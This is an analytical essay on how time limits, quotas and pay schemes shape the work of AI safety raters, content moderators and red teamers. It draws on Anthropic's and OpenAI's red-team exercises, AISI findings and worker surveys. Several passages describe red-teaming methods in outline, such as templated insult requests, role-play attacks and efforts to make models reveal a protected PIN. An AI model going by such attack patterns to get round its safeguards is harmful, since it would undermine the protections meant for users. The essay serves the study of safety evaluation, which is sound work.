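An experiment by Langenkamp, in *When Hatred Becomes Mundane*, more closely resembles a rater's working day. People read a set of offensive statements, then rated how offensive those and some new ones were on a seven-point scale. Contrary to the main prediction, they didn't rate the repeated statements as less offensive than the new ones. But they rated statements that came later in the session as less offensive than earlier ones, possibly because of dulled reactions, boredom or a change in how they used the scale.

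Exposure may also make people stricter. In an experiment reported in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, people who had just read examples of hate speech were less likely to agree that others should be free to express deeply offensive opinions. However, someone could favor stricter rules on speech while becoming used to the insults.

The previous item can also affect a rating. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found clear signs in three crowdsourced datasets that one item influences the label or score of the next. A low-quality item could push the following score up or down. A reply that encourages violence might make a mildly rude one after it seem harmless, or it might put the rater on guard and make the rude reply seem worse. Hurry could plausibly strengthen either effect, since a rater who takes in less of the current item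 has more reason to rely on the previous one. Shuffling the items separately for each rater would spread these effects across items, but it would not stop everyone's ratings from drifting down over a long shift.

### How much raters disagree without a time limit

Any effect of time has to show up against the ordinary disagreement between raters. For the red-team attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected, Fleiss's kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 for success or failure. The formula behind those figures is:

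kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

The attackers reported success in about 35% of their attacks. Two people who each said "success" at random at that rate would agree 54.5% of the time (0.35² + 0.65²). Assuming the same rate, a kappa of 0.49 corresponds to agreement on about 77% of attacks, which is only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

The 0.32 overstates the disagreement, because this version of kappa counts a 3 against a 4 as just as much disagreement as a 0 against a 4. Leaving out the attackers, who were judging their own work, raised the yes-or-no figure to 0.55. All of these ratings describe how well an attack succeeded, and judging how much harm a reply would do may be harder. Ganguli and colleagues also asked for harmfulness ratings, but saw no clear signal in them and didn't report them.

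Much of the disagreement comes from differences between raters. Hettiachchi and colleagues, reviewing earlier work on hate speech, cite a 50-country study in which hatefulness scores for comments varied more between individuals than between countries. *Who and What?* (2026), which reanalyses four datasets of harmful language, suggests that people's attitudes to the particular item may explain more of the variation than broad traits such as gender. An experimenter comparing two time limits would therefore need many raters in each group, or would have to test the same raters under both limits, to be sure that the time limit caused a small difference in severity ratings.

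Existing datasets can't easily fill the gap, even when they record time, because careful researchers often remove the fastest raters, as Aroyo and colleagues did with some of theirs. This improves the data, but it also removes ratings that might have shown the effects of haste.

Time per item can also be the wrong thing to record. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 104 people each rated ten items, and 60 of them first completed a step designed to draw out their own experience. Those 60 gave an average harm rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 for the others, although they spent no longer on each item (198 seconds against 210, a difference that could be chance). The preparation accounted for the extra time in their sessions, which had a median length of 51 minutes instead of 44. An employer with a quota to meet would be tempted to cut the preparation, and records of time per item would not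 show the change.

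## What red-team exercises show about time and pay

Red teamers have to search for harmful outputs, unlike raters, who judge the outputs they are given. Time pressure can therefore change which attacks red teamers try as well as what they notice in the replies. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned red teamers different amounts of time. The evidence comes from records of separate exercises, which differ in their people, targets and pay as well as their length.

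### How long red teamers get

In their 2026 review of red-teaming work, Feffer and colleagues could sort only nine of the 38 manual exercises by duration. Two took less than an hour, four took hours or days, and three took weeks. If the other 29 reports don't give a duration, readers can't tell whether an exercise found few harms because the model was safe or because testers didn't search for long.

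Some organisers limit effort by message or conversation length rather than time. One exercise in the review capped each message at 30 words. A competition gave zero points to any attack that needed more than a set number of turns, so participants earned nothing for harms that appeared only late in a conversation.

Feffer and colleagues also tested how much the wording of the instructions affects the results. They adapted the instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions and gave each version to an AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1%) than when they left it undefined (18.7%). The kind of harm named in the instructions changed the odds of success nearly as much as the choice of model did.

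The examples and definitions came with the original instructions, so other differences between the five exercises may explain part of those gaps. The attackers were also AI agents, which don't get tired or worry about their hourly earnings, and the researchers kept fixed limits on time and other resources. The simulations are good evidence that an organiser's choices can affect what a red team finds, but they don't show how giving people less time would change the results.

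### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

Ganguli and colleagues describe pay, the number of attacks and results in unusual detail in their 2022 account of Anthropic's red-team exercise. Over eight months, 324 American workers made 38,961 attacks. Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, supplied 307 of them, who earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. The other 17 workers came from the freelancing site Upwork and earned $20 an hour.

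The researchers found that people could finish at least two sets an hour, so the piece rate met California's minimum wage of $15 an hour. At that pace, a worker has six minutes per conversation to plan the attack, compare two replies at every turn and rate the result. A worker who took three minutes would earn $30 to $38 an hour.

Some workers sped up by writing a template that asked for an insulting term for some group, beginning with some letter, and then repeatedly changing the group and the letter. Twenty groups and 26 letters would give 520 attacks, worth $780 to $988 at these rates, and nearly all would test the same weakness. Ganguli and colleagues link this habit to the piece rate.

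That fits the theory, so the link to pay is plausible, but nobody measured it. The researchers don't report how common such attacks were or whether the hourly workers made fewer of them. That comparison would have been weak anyway, because there were only 17 hourly workers, all from a different website.

About 50 workers made about 80% of the attacks, or roughly 620 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. At six minutes per conversation, 620 attacks would take 62 hours. Workers differed widely in how effective they were, but the researchers' conclusions about which models were hardest to attack stayed the same when they adjusted for this and for the most prolific workers. Repetitive attacks can still be enough to rank models, as long as each model faces similar ones, but finding unknown harms requires attacks that differ from one another.

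The search had gaps despite tens of thousands of attacks. The researchers saw no attacks that asked for harmful computer code, although the models had learned some programming. When Anthropic's own staff attacked the models informally, they found kinds of successful attack that were missing from the workers' data. The staff knew the systems better and weren't paid by the piece, so either expertise or time could explain the difference.

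Reviewers sorted 1,000 sampled attacks by type of harm. Among the five most common types, attempts to get non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying or cheating, succeeded more often than attempts to get hate speech, discrimination, violence or bullying. The researchers suggest the unethical behaviour may have been subtler. If so, a pay scheme that encourages quick requests for insults steers people toward harms the models already resist fairly well.

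The success rates may be inaccurate, though. People may have been too quick to count an attack as successful when the harm was vague, or they may have missed subtle harms and recorded successful attacks as failures. Ofcom warns that inexperienced reviewers are especially likely to miss or misjudge harmful output.

Other companies have bought longer stretches of time from fewer people. Ofcom reports that OpenAI had 50 experts test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each, apparently for about $100 an hour, or $50,000 to $200,000 in total. The attacks in Anthropic's exercise would have cost $58,000 to $74,000 if all the workers had earned the piece rate. For broadly similar sums, Anthropic got up to about 3,900 hours of crowd work and OpenAI got 500 to 2,000 hours of expert work. The published figures don't show which approach found more serious faults for the money.

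### What fits into a session

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment in South Korea. The 20 participants were students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, a group that many Koreans look down on. After a 20-minute lesson, they had 45 minutes to get chatbots to express this prejudice.

The participants made 82 attacks, an average of 4.1 each, so an attack took about 11 minutes, including documentation. Conversations averaged 6.7 turns, and the longest had 26. The participants judged 52 attacks successful and 16 unsuccessful, and were unsure about the other 14.

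Most participants got stuck at first, as conversations stalled and prompts failed, but they improved quickly after their first success. Kim and colleagues don't say how long that first success took. A slow start matters more in a short session, since ten unproductive minutes would use up 22% of a 45-minute session but only 2% of an eight-hour day.

Fourteen of the 20 said that 45 minutes was too short, and many were disappointed to stop, but they didn't feel especially rushed. On a standard workload questionnaire scored from 1 to 10, they rated their effort at 8.4 and the mental demand at 7.0, but time pressure at only 5.5. The limit may have kept them from trying some of their ideas without making them much more careless about the ones they did try. Counting errors in their work would not measure the loss of those untried ideas.

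These participants also reused what worked. One made eight attacks, five of which had the chatbot play a role, with a different character each time. Everyone received $38 for a visit of two to two and a half hours, however many attacks they made, so they couldn't have repeated attacks to earn more. Some of the repetition at Anthropic might have happened under hourly pay too. But the Korean participant's variations were more useful than changing a letter, because a job interview and a blind date can bring out different prejudices.

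Participants' distress rose sharply during the task. One person asked to stop ten minutes early, and five had reactions that led the researchers to recommend follow-up support. People who have lived with a stereotype may be the best at spotting its subtle forms, but a longer session may also hurt them more. The experiment had only one session length, so we can't tell from it when the harm would outweigh the benefit of more time.

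A much larger public exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. About 2,200 people attacked eight language models in 50-minute turns and scored points for completing set challenges. The organisers' transparency report counts more than 17,000 conversations, or about eight per person. If everyone took one turn, each conversation lasted about six minutes. If each person needed ten minutes to get started, that would have taken some 370 hours in total. Such an event can show which faults many different people can find quickly, but it is poorly suited to faults that take an afternoon to find.

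Faults of that slower kind may be getting more common, at least in some areas. Expert testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) look for methods that bypass a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that defeating the safeguards against biological misuse took 40 times as long on one as on the other. Although the testers succeeded against every system, Computer Weekly reports that the time they needed rose from minutes to several hours across several generations of models.

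A 40-fold increase turns a ten-minute job into one of 6 hours and 40 minutes. A red team that always worked in 50-minute sessions would defeat the first model but probably not the second. The team would be right to report progress, since the second model is harder to misuse, but wrong to conclude that its safeguards held. AISI found this increase only for certain models and types of request, so 50-minute sessions might still be long enough for others.

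### Many short sessions or a few long ones

An organiser with 600 minutes of working time to spend could hire sixty people for ten minutes each or ten people for an hour. A simple model shows when the choice matters. Say that a red teamer has the same small chance of finding a particular fault in every minute of attack. If λ (lambda) is the rate of discovery per minute, the chance of having found the fault after t minutes is

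chance found = 1 − e^(−λt)

Here e is about 2.718, and e^(−λt) is the chance that one person doesn't find the fault in t minutes. If λ is 0.01, or roughly a 1% chance each minute, that person has a 45% chance of finding the fault within an hour.

Some faults are open to attack from the first minute. To reach a deeper one, a red teamer may first have to learn how the system reacts, or build up a long conversation. Call this start-up time τ (tau). Only the minutes after τ can produce the discovery, so if n people work separately for t minutes each, the chance that at least one of them finds the fault is

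chance found = 1 − e^(−λn(t − τ))

as long as t is greater than τ. Otherwise the chance is zero. The table uses a λ of 0.01 throughout. In its last column, only one person in ten has the knowledge or experience to find the fault at all.

| How the 600 minutes are split | No start-up time | Start-up time of 20 minutes | Same start-up time, only one person in ten able to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
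| 60 people for 10 minutes | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 people for 30 minutes | 99.8% | 86.5% | 17% |
| 10 people for 60 minutes | 99.8% | 98.2% | 28% |
| 5 people for 120 minutes | 99.8% | 99.3% | 28% |
| 1 person for 600 minutes | 99.8% | 99.7% | 10% |

How ten hours of testing are split among people makes no difference to whether they find the fault, unless each person needs time to get started. If that takes twenty minutes, sixty people in ten-minute sessions never find the fault, nor would a thousand. Ten people with an hour each almost always find it, although they spend a third of their time getting started.

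Giving all the time to one person would also be a mistake, as the last column shows. That person will probably be one of the nine in ten who can't find the fault, however long they have. An organiser who doesn't know who has the right background does best with several people and sessions much longer than the start-up time.

Software testing offers a partial check. In *More Testers*, Mäntylä and Itkonen (2013) had 130 students look for defects in a program by hand. Some had two hours, and the others had no time limit. Five time-limited testers found 71% more defects in a combined ten hours than one tester without a limit found in 9.9 hours.

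This result is close to a comparison of the last two rows of the table, so it doesn't show that haste itself helps. Five people who notice different things will find more faults between them than one person, even after each has spent time getting started. Two hours was also long enough for the students to learn the program and then test it. The experiment supports dividing the work among several people, but not into ten-minute pieces. Larger groups also produce more duplicate and invalid reports, and Mäntylä and Itkonen say a group's size should take this into account.

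AISI's 40-fold increase could reflect a lower rate of discovery, a longer start-up time or both, and the remedies differ. If λ fell from 0.01 to 0.00025 and nothing else changed, 600 minutes would give a 14% chance of success however the organiser divided them, and adding people could make up the shortfall. If the start-up time had grown from minutes to hours, extra people working short sessions would find nothing. An organiser can't tell which happened from the total number of expert hours, but could find out by recording when each discovery comes within a session. If none ever come in the first half hour, sessions shorter than that would be wasted.

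A real red teamer's chance of success changes over time. It falls as they run out of ideas, which favours bringing in new people, or rises as they learn, which favours letting the same people continue. Red teamers can also help each other get started. Kim and colleagues' participants said that seeing other people's successful prompts would have been more useful than the general templates they received. But a team that shares its early successes may settle on one line of attack, so that ten people explore little more than one would.

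CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't guarantee that none does. Under the model, how much reassurance a failed search gives depends on how the hours are divided into sessions. Suppose an organiser thinks an AI system is equally likely to have the deep fault or not. If ten people search for an hour each and find nothing, the chance of the fault falls from 50% to about 2%. If sixty people search for ten minutes each and find nothing, it stays at 50%, although both reports would list ten hours of searching and no findings.

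Some companies may not mind missing faults that take a long conversation to find. An expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to fix a weakness that appears only after, say, more than 20 exchanges, because ordinary users rarely go on that long. That reasoning is sound for harms people run into by accident but poor for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can spend a whole weekend on one goal and then publish the method, so others don't have to work it out themselves.

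### Paying for what people find

Pay can give red teamers a reason to keep going after the easy attacks fail. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) tried this with a shared bounty in an exercise at OpenAI, described in *IH-Challenge*. They tested whether models keep following a higher-priority instruction, such as one to keep a PIN secret, when a user tries to talk them out of it. They hired 127 remote workers in the United States, who each attacked ten combinations of a system and a type of task.

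On top of base pay, Guo and colleagues put $30 into a pot for every worker assigned to a combination, and the workers who succeeded split it. Usually 17 workers had the same combination, so the pot was $510. If only one worker succeeded, that worker got all of it, and if all 17 had succeeded, each would have got $30. The researchers wanted people to try hard on difficult tasks and to keep their methods to themselves, since shared methods would make individual workers look more capable than they were.

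The last column of this table is an estimate of what a success was worth. It assumes 17 workers per combination, each with the average chance of success for that system.

| System under attack | Average attempts per task | Success rate | Estimated bounty per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33 | 36.2% | $83 |
| Model retrained to resist such attacks | 52 | 11.7% | $225 |
| Retrained model with a second AI checking its replies | 43 | 7.1% | $302 |

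The pot makes up for much of the added difficulty. On these assumptions, a worker could expect to earn $30 in bounty from each combination on the original model and $21 on the best-protected system, even though success there was only a fifth as likely. With a flat payment of $83 per success, the expected bounty would have fallen from $30 to $6, and a sensible worker would have chosen easier targets.

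Workers made more attempts on the two harder systems, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign of greater effort. Part of the increase may have occurred only because people have no reason to continue once they succeed, and fewer succeed early against a harder system. Workers also made fewer attempts on the best-protected system than on the retrained model alone, so some may have given up. Every group was offered the same bounty, so its effect on persistence is unknown.

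The scheme also relied on a short computer program that could check every success. The organisers could see exactly what they were paying for, which removes the usual objection to paying by results. Nobody can write such a program to detect subtle stereotypes in friendly answers, so a bounty for finding them would bring back the disagreements between human judges.

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, paid outside hackers for each weakness they found in its AI features. Ofcom reports that Snap gave them a list, which at first contained about a hundred descriptions of prohibited images to try to produce. Paying for findings avoids rewarding people for hundreds of pointless attempts, but it can still favour shallow faults. If a shallow fault takes 20 minutes to find on average, including start-up time, and a deep one takes 120, the payment for the deep one has to be six times as large to be equally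 attractive. Hackers may also earn nothing for finding a harm that isn't on the list.

Lists can narrow a search even when nobody earns a bounty. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports how 17 people involved in red teaming in China described their work. One was on a four-person team that checked the comments an AI system writes under posts on a large social media platform. Each member was assigned a set of keywords, and the team's discussions didn't go beyond those words. More time would have helped them check the keywords more thoroughly, but would not by itself have led them to a harm nobody had listed.

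Hourly pay removes the reason to rush, but it doesn't reward anyone for moving on from a comfortable line of attack. Feffer and colleagues mention one exercise that paid security professionals $2,000 for ten hours of work. An organiser paying that much would presumably monitor how they spent the time. Crowd workers earning a few dollars per task aren't monitored in this way, so organisers have to rely more on the pay formula to guide their work.

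### Less time before release

Companies may also be reducing the total time allowed for testing. Ofcom says that OpenAI's experts tested GPT-4 over six months before its release in 2023. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automated tests. Automation can greatly increase the number of attacks tried per day, so a shorter period doesn't have to mean a smaller search. But people also need time to learn how a new model behaves, and if that takes weeks, hiring more of them for a few days won't replace it. Ren and colleagues found that red teaming often happens after a product is finished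 and just before its release. Earlier delays are then likely to reduce the time left for testing, and testers can find a fault that would take months to fix only days before release.

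## Reports from moderators and AI raters who work to quotas

Moderators and raters can describe how people save time when they have a target to meet every working day, which experiments rarely capture. Their accounts, which come from interviews, surveys and leaked documents, are good evidence of which shortcuts people take, but poor evidence of how many errors result or whether a quota caused them. Workplaces with strict quotas often also have low pay, little training and distressing material, any of which could lead to bad judgements. Separating these causes requires the kind of records that some other inspection professions keep.

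### Nineteen seconds per item

Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025), in *To let content be or not be*, interviewed 16 commercial content moderators in India about how they make decisions. Tania Chatterjee, who led the study, also used screen sharing to see how moderators chose their work. The moderators routinely received about 1,500 items per eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). That is about 19 seconds per item if they took no breaks. Users or an algorithm had already flagged the items as possible problems. Some came from the United States, South America, Europe or the Middle East, so moderators might have to recognise insults from other regions in that time.

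The moderators also had to be right at least 95% of the time, which on 1,500 items allows 75 mistakes a day. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Within and Without* describes separate fieldwork in India, including 38 interviews with moderators, contracting companies, trade unions and others. It also reports targets for both quantity and quality, and says moderators often had only a few seconds to make a decision. Others besides Chatterjee's 16 people therefore faced this pressure, though other workplaces may have had quite different quotas.

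Moderators coped partly by taking the quick items first and leaving complicated ones waiting. They also relied on tools that remove flagged words or phrases, because this was faster than judging the context. De-ranking a post leaves it online but shows it to fewer people. On some platforms this took four steps, while removing the post took two. A 28-year-old audio moderator "would never recommend de-ranking content as it would take time", according to NRI Affairs' *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed*.

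These shortcuts produce both misses and false alarms. A harmful post that needs careful thought stays online while it waits, which for users is the same as a miss, and a harmless post that quotes a flagged word is removed. The choice between removal and de-ranking also produces errors of severity. A moderator may see correctly that a post is only mildly harmful but apply the penalty for a serious violation to save two steps. Anyone who later used the platform's records to study severity would wrongly conclude that the moderator had thought the post very harmful.

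If the two steps take five seconds per item and 300 of the day's items deserve de-ranking, doing them properly takes 25 minutes, which is enough time for 78 other items.

Nobody checked these moderators' decisions against an answer key, so the study gives no error rate. It is also hard to say how much the quota affected their behaviour, since they had limited training and might have avoided difficult cases anyway. The evidence that the quota was a cause is strongest for de-ranking, because the audio moderator gave time as the reason and the extra steps would take longer.

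### A good score with the hard cases left over

Taking the easy items first can improve a moderator's accuracy score. Suppose 7% of the items in a large shared queue are hard and take 75 seconds each, while the rest take 15. Moderators get 97% of the easy items right and 65% of the hard ones.

| | Takes items as they come | Takes only easy items |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items decided | 1,395 | 1,500 |
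| Hard items decided | 105 | 0 |
| Time needed | 8 hours | 6 hours 15 minutes |
| Accuracy | 94.8% | 97.0% |

The moderator who takes items as they come barely meets the quota and misses the 95% accuracy target. The one who leaves every hard case to colleagues comfortably meets both, with an hour and three-quarters to spare. If all the moderators skip the hard cases, nobody decides them, so they stay in the queue and never count as mistakes. Skipping works only while there are enough easy items, and a platform could prevent it by handing out items in a fixed order. Moderators would then have to save time by deciding the hard cases faster.

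Published error rates have a similar gap. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first worldwide figures for enforcement precision, the share of its actions against content that were correct. Precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, according to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, so roughly one removal in ten was wrong. That came to more than 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in three months. Automated systems do much of this enforcement, so these aren't error rates for human moderators.

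Precision also leaves out the harmful posts that moderators fail to remove. If a team reviews 1,000 posts, removes 200 of them, 20 wrongly, and leaves up 30 harmful ones, its precision is 90% and its accuracy is 95%, but it has missed 30 of the 210 harmful posts, or one in seven.

Meta also said that its weekly enforcement mistakes had fallen by more than 90% since January 2025, when it began to allow more speech. Much of that fall may come from a higher threshold for removing content, since a platform that removes less will also remove less by mistake. The measured share of adult nudity and sexual activity on its platforms rose, which is consistent with more lenient enforcement but could also result from a change in how Meta measures it.

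### Three minutes to check an answer

Raters who judge chatbots' answers usually have minutes rather than seconds, but they also have more to read and check. For *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, Alba (2023) interviewed six people who worked on Google's products through outside firms. According to documents Alba saw, they had as little as three minutes to audit an answer from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The topics included state laws and doses of medicine, in which the raters had no special expertise.

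A 200-word answer takes about 50 seconds to read, which leaves 130 seconds of a three-minute limit. If looking up a fact takes 90 seconds, the rater has time to check only one. An answer about a drug may easily contain three facts that matter, such as the dose, the daily maximum and the medicines it interacts with.

Google's written guidelines discouraged thorough checks anyway. Raters had to make sure that answers contained nothing inaccurate or misleading, but only on the basis of what they already knew or a "quick web search". In judging helpfulness, they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check". In one example, an answer about who Michael Jackson was gave the wrong year for his film *Moonwalker*, and Google classed this as a minor error. That seems reasonable, but the instructions also used the dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure medicine, as an example, and a single wrong number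 there could do serious harm. A longer deadline would not have helped much with such errors unless Google had also changed the instructions.

Google replied that some of the raters who worried about accuracy may have been testing tone or presentation instead. It also said that their ratings didn't directly change Bard's answers and that it had other ways to improve accuracy. The first point is fair, because a rater can judge whether an answer is polite without checking a dose. But if most raters on a project are judging tone, many people may read an answer without anyone checking its accuracy.

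The readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment on persuasive AI answers also had a three-minute limit, and they approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers from the trained models. They had a single text to search, while Bard's raters had the whole web, which contains more of the facts they needed but takes longer to search.

Workers and companies disagree about who sets the pace. Ed Stackhouse, a rater at the contractor Appen, warned Congress in May 2023 that hurried reviews could make Bard "dangerous". He told Alba that an automated system flagged raters for taking too long. Google denied this and said that its suppliers, as the employers, decide working conditions. Google raters wrote in an opinion article for Fortune (2024) that Google itself assigns their time limits. If the client pays for a fixed number of minutes per task, the supplier may be unable to change the limits.

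Workers at GlobalLogic, another Google contractor, say it has set demanding targets for both speed and accuracy. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that content moderators there had to be 97% accurate while managers forbade them to ask each other too many questions. GlobalLogic had restricted workers' online chats soon after union members used them to distribute a survey about pay and conditions. Whatever the motive, the limit on questions could lead to more missed harms, because a moderator who meets an unfamiliar coded insult might learn its meaning from a colleague in ten seconds but need several minutes to find it alone. GlobalLogic declined to comment, and Google said that Hitachi, GlobalLogic's parent company, was responsible for employment conditions.

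### Seventy passages or 250

Sama, an outsourcing firm with an office in Nairobi, labelled text for OpenAI from November 2021 until early 2022. Its workers read descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, and OpenAI used their labels to build a program that detects such content in ChatGPT's output and in training data. Perrigo (2023) interviewed four of the roughly three dozen workers and read hundreds of pages of internal documents for *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*.

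Three of the workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the number was 70, and OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets. Passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. The table assumes an average of 500 words and a reading speed of 240 words a minute.

| Passages per shift | Average time per passage | Time left after reading it once |
|---|---|---|
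| 70 (Sama) | 7 min 43 s | 5 min 38 s |
| 150 (workers' lower figure) | 3 min 36 s | 1 min 31 s |
| 250 (workers' higher figure) | 2 min 10 s | 5 s |

A worker with 70 passages could read each one twice and still have time to think, but one who read all of 250 passages would have five seconds to choose each label and no time for breaks. Whether these labels came from careful reading or from skimming therefore depends on how many passages workers had to label, which outsiders can't establish without Sama's work records. Both figures could be accurate if supervisors expected more than the official target.

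One passage shows what a worker could miss by skimming. The start of a sexual story made clear that one character had not consented, but a later part made this ambiguous. The worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence, and the document that Perrigo saw contains no answer. A worker who skipped the beginning might have seen no reason to ask. The question also shows that at least some workers read long passages carefully despite the quota.

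Workers earned a commission for meeting targets that included both accuracy and speed. The most junior took home at least $1.32 an hour, and up to $1.44 if they exceeded every target. Sama gave a higher range, from $1.46 to $3.74. By the workers' figures, exceeding every target added at most 12 cents an hour, or 9%. That is a much weaker incentive than a piece rate, and fear of losing the job may have mattered more.

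### When the estimate is too short

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is the best survey of such work in the United States. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which organises staff and contractors at Google's parent company, and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 people who train, test or moderate for AI and technology companies, and interviewed 15 of them. The union announced the results in September 2025 (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025).

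About 110 respondents (69%) had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task. More than half of these said the estimates were often too short for accurate work. More than 60% at least occasionally escalated or skipped a task for that reason, and 33% did so frequently every week.

The survey combines escalating and skipping, so its figures don't show how often difficult material reaches someone who has time to read it. A safety team would want raters to escalate a long, doubtful conversation to someone with more time, whereas skipping it may just pass it to another hurried rater.

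These percentages are also a poor guide to how common the problem is. The organisers tested the questionnaire on union members, then advertised it on social media and through workers' networks, where people with complaints were probably more likely to answer. A union has an interest in the findings, and the write-up contains slips, such as calling 31% "nearly a quarter". But a biased sample can still contain accurate descriptions of how the work is done, and several respondents explain how an estimate of time can affect pay.

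One rater for Telus, a company that supplies raters to Google, had five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules. Some videos lasted up to three hours, and five minutes covers less than 3% of a video that long at normal speed. The rater believed that Telus paid only for the estimated time, however long a task took. If so, raters who were slower than the estimate were in effect paid by the task. Telus workers in the survey reported pay of around $14 an hour. At that rate, a five-minute task earns $1.17, and a rater who spends ten minutes on it makes $7 an hour.

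Other workers worried about their ranking. A contractor at Digitive, a staffing firm that supplies GlobalLogic, said that people wondered whether they ranked in the middle or at the top, at a time of frequent layoffs. Another recalled a manager warning, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". The supplier was competing for a Google project, and the manager apparently saw speed as a way to win it. Suppliers in such a contest have a reason to promise shorter times than their rivals, and the client may have trouble seeing the resulting loss in quality.

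Some complaints would remain even with generous deadlines. Among respondents, 46% said that at least several times a week they received tasks they weren't trained for. Half found the standards for keeping their jobs somewhat unclear, and another 36% found them very unclear. A business expert who worked for Outlier, a platform for freelance AI trainers, said that a reviewer without business expertise had marked down their work. Managers then told people marked down this way to raise their average by doing more tasks instead of appealing. Experts who lose marks for correct but unusual judgements learn to give the expected answer.

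Google also changed how raters should handle subjects they don't understand. According to the survey's organisers, raters used to pass specialised answers to someone with more knowledge, but since late 2024 Google has encouraged them to rate the parts they understand. A rater could then give a good score to a clear, polite medical answer that gives the wrong dose.

### Two hours to break the model

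Red teamers can also lose pay when time runs out. A former Outlier worker described an adversarial probing project in which workers had two hours to make an AI system fail. They had to keep working on the same task until it did, and they earned nothing if it didn't fail within that time.

This rule rewards familiar attacks. If a task pays $40 and a well-known trick has an 80% chance of working within two hours, trying it earns $32 on average, while exploring a new kind of harm with a 30% chance of success earns $12. Workers also have more reason to choose the familiar trick as models become harder to break. By contrast, OpenAI's shared bounty paid more per success when fewer people succeeded, and its workers also received base pay.

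The deadline may also affect judgements of severity. Someone with five minutes left after two hours of unpaid work has a strong reason to submit a doubtful failure as a real one. If the company keeps records only of completed tasks, it also loses the sessions in which the system didn't fail, which are the best evidence that its safeguards work. The system would then look weaker than it is against the attacks people tried, while harms that take longer to find would not appear at all. One worker's account doesn't show how many projects used such a rule or what the results looked like, but it does show that the rule would reward workers who submit a failure before the deadline.

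### Handing the work to a chatbot

Raters can now save time by using a chatbot, an option that older studies of crowd work did not have to consider. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, from internal documents, that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors summarise what the user wants, then rate and criticise several possible replies. They must also escalate anything that raises a safety concern. A chatbot can do most of these steps in seconds, but the contractors' employers forbid them to use one.

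Some contractors use AI to do their work even when it is prohibited. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. One said that supervisors had caught "tons" of workers using AI in a group of thousands. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts prohibit AI use and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

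A dismissed contractor said they had "needed a little boost" and "felt no joy in the work", and did not cite time pressure. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, chose replies at random or deliberately picked the worst one because they opposed the work. These accounts do not support the idea that quotas drive people to use chatbots. A tight deadline or a piece rate would make using a chatbot more tempting, but so does boredom, which a longer time limit would not fix.

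The supervisors' methods also make it hard to count such cases. Supervisors look for repeated words, certain punctuation and very fast work, and they may not use AI-detection software, which one internal document calls unreliable. A contractor who lets a chatbot write the answer, changes a few words and waits ten minutes could easily escape notice. Some honest people who write like a chatbot or work fast may lose their jobs.

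For safety ratings, the main danger is that several raters may consult the same chatbot. If five raters judge independently and each has a 70% chance of catching a subtle harm, a majority will catch it about 84% of the time. But if three of them paste the reply into the same chatbot and copy its verdict, that verdict will always be the majority's. If the chatbot catches only 40% of such harms, the panel will also catch only 40%, however careful the other two raters are.

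OpenAI is paying for human judgement, partly to find faults that its models don't recognise, and a contractor who uses ChatGPT to judge ChatGPT is likely to overlook the same faults. Current models may well be better than a hurried person at some of these tasks, though, and a chatbot that caught 95% of the harms would improve the panel's results.

### The humans in Meta's comparison

Meta planned to raise AI's share of moderation reviews from about half to more than 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which cites the Financial Times. The newspaper expects this to save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the reason and says its AI makes 13% fewer errors than humans and catches 10% more violations. One insider objects that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that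 there is too little oversight for such a fast change.

Meta's figures and the insider's complaint can both be right. Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts break the rules. If human moderators catch 160 of those and wrongly flag 60 harmless posts, they make 100 errors, counting the 40 violations they miss. A model that catches 10% more violations finds 176 and misses 24. If it also makes 13% fewer errors, it makes 87, of which 63 must be false alarms. The model makes fewer errors overall but removes slightly more harmless posts than the humans do.

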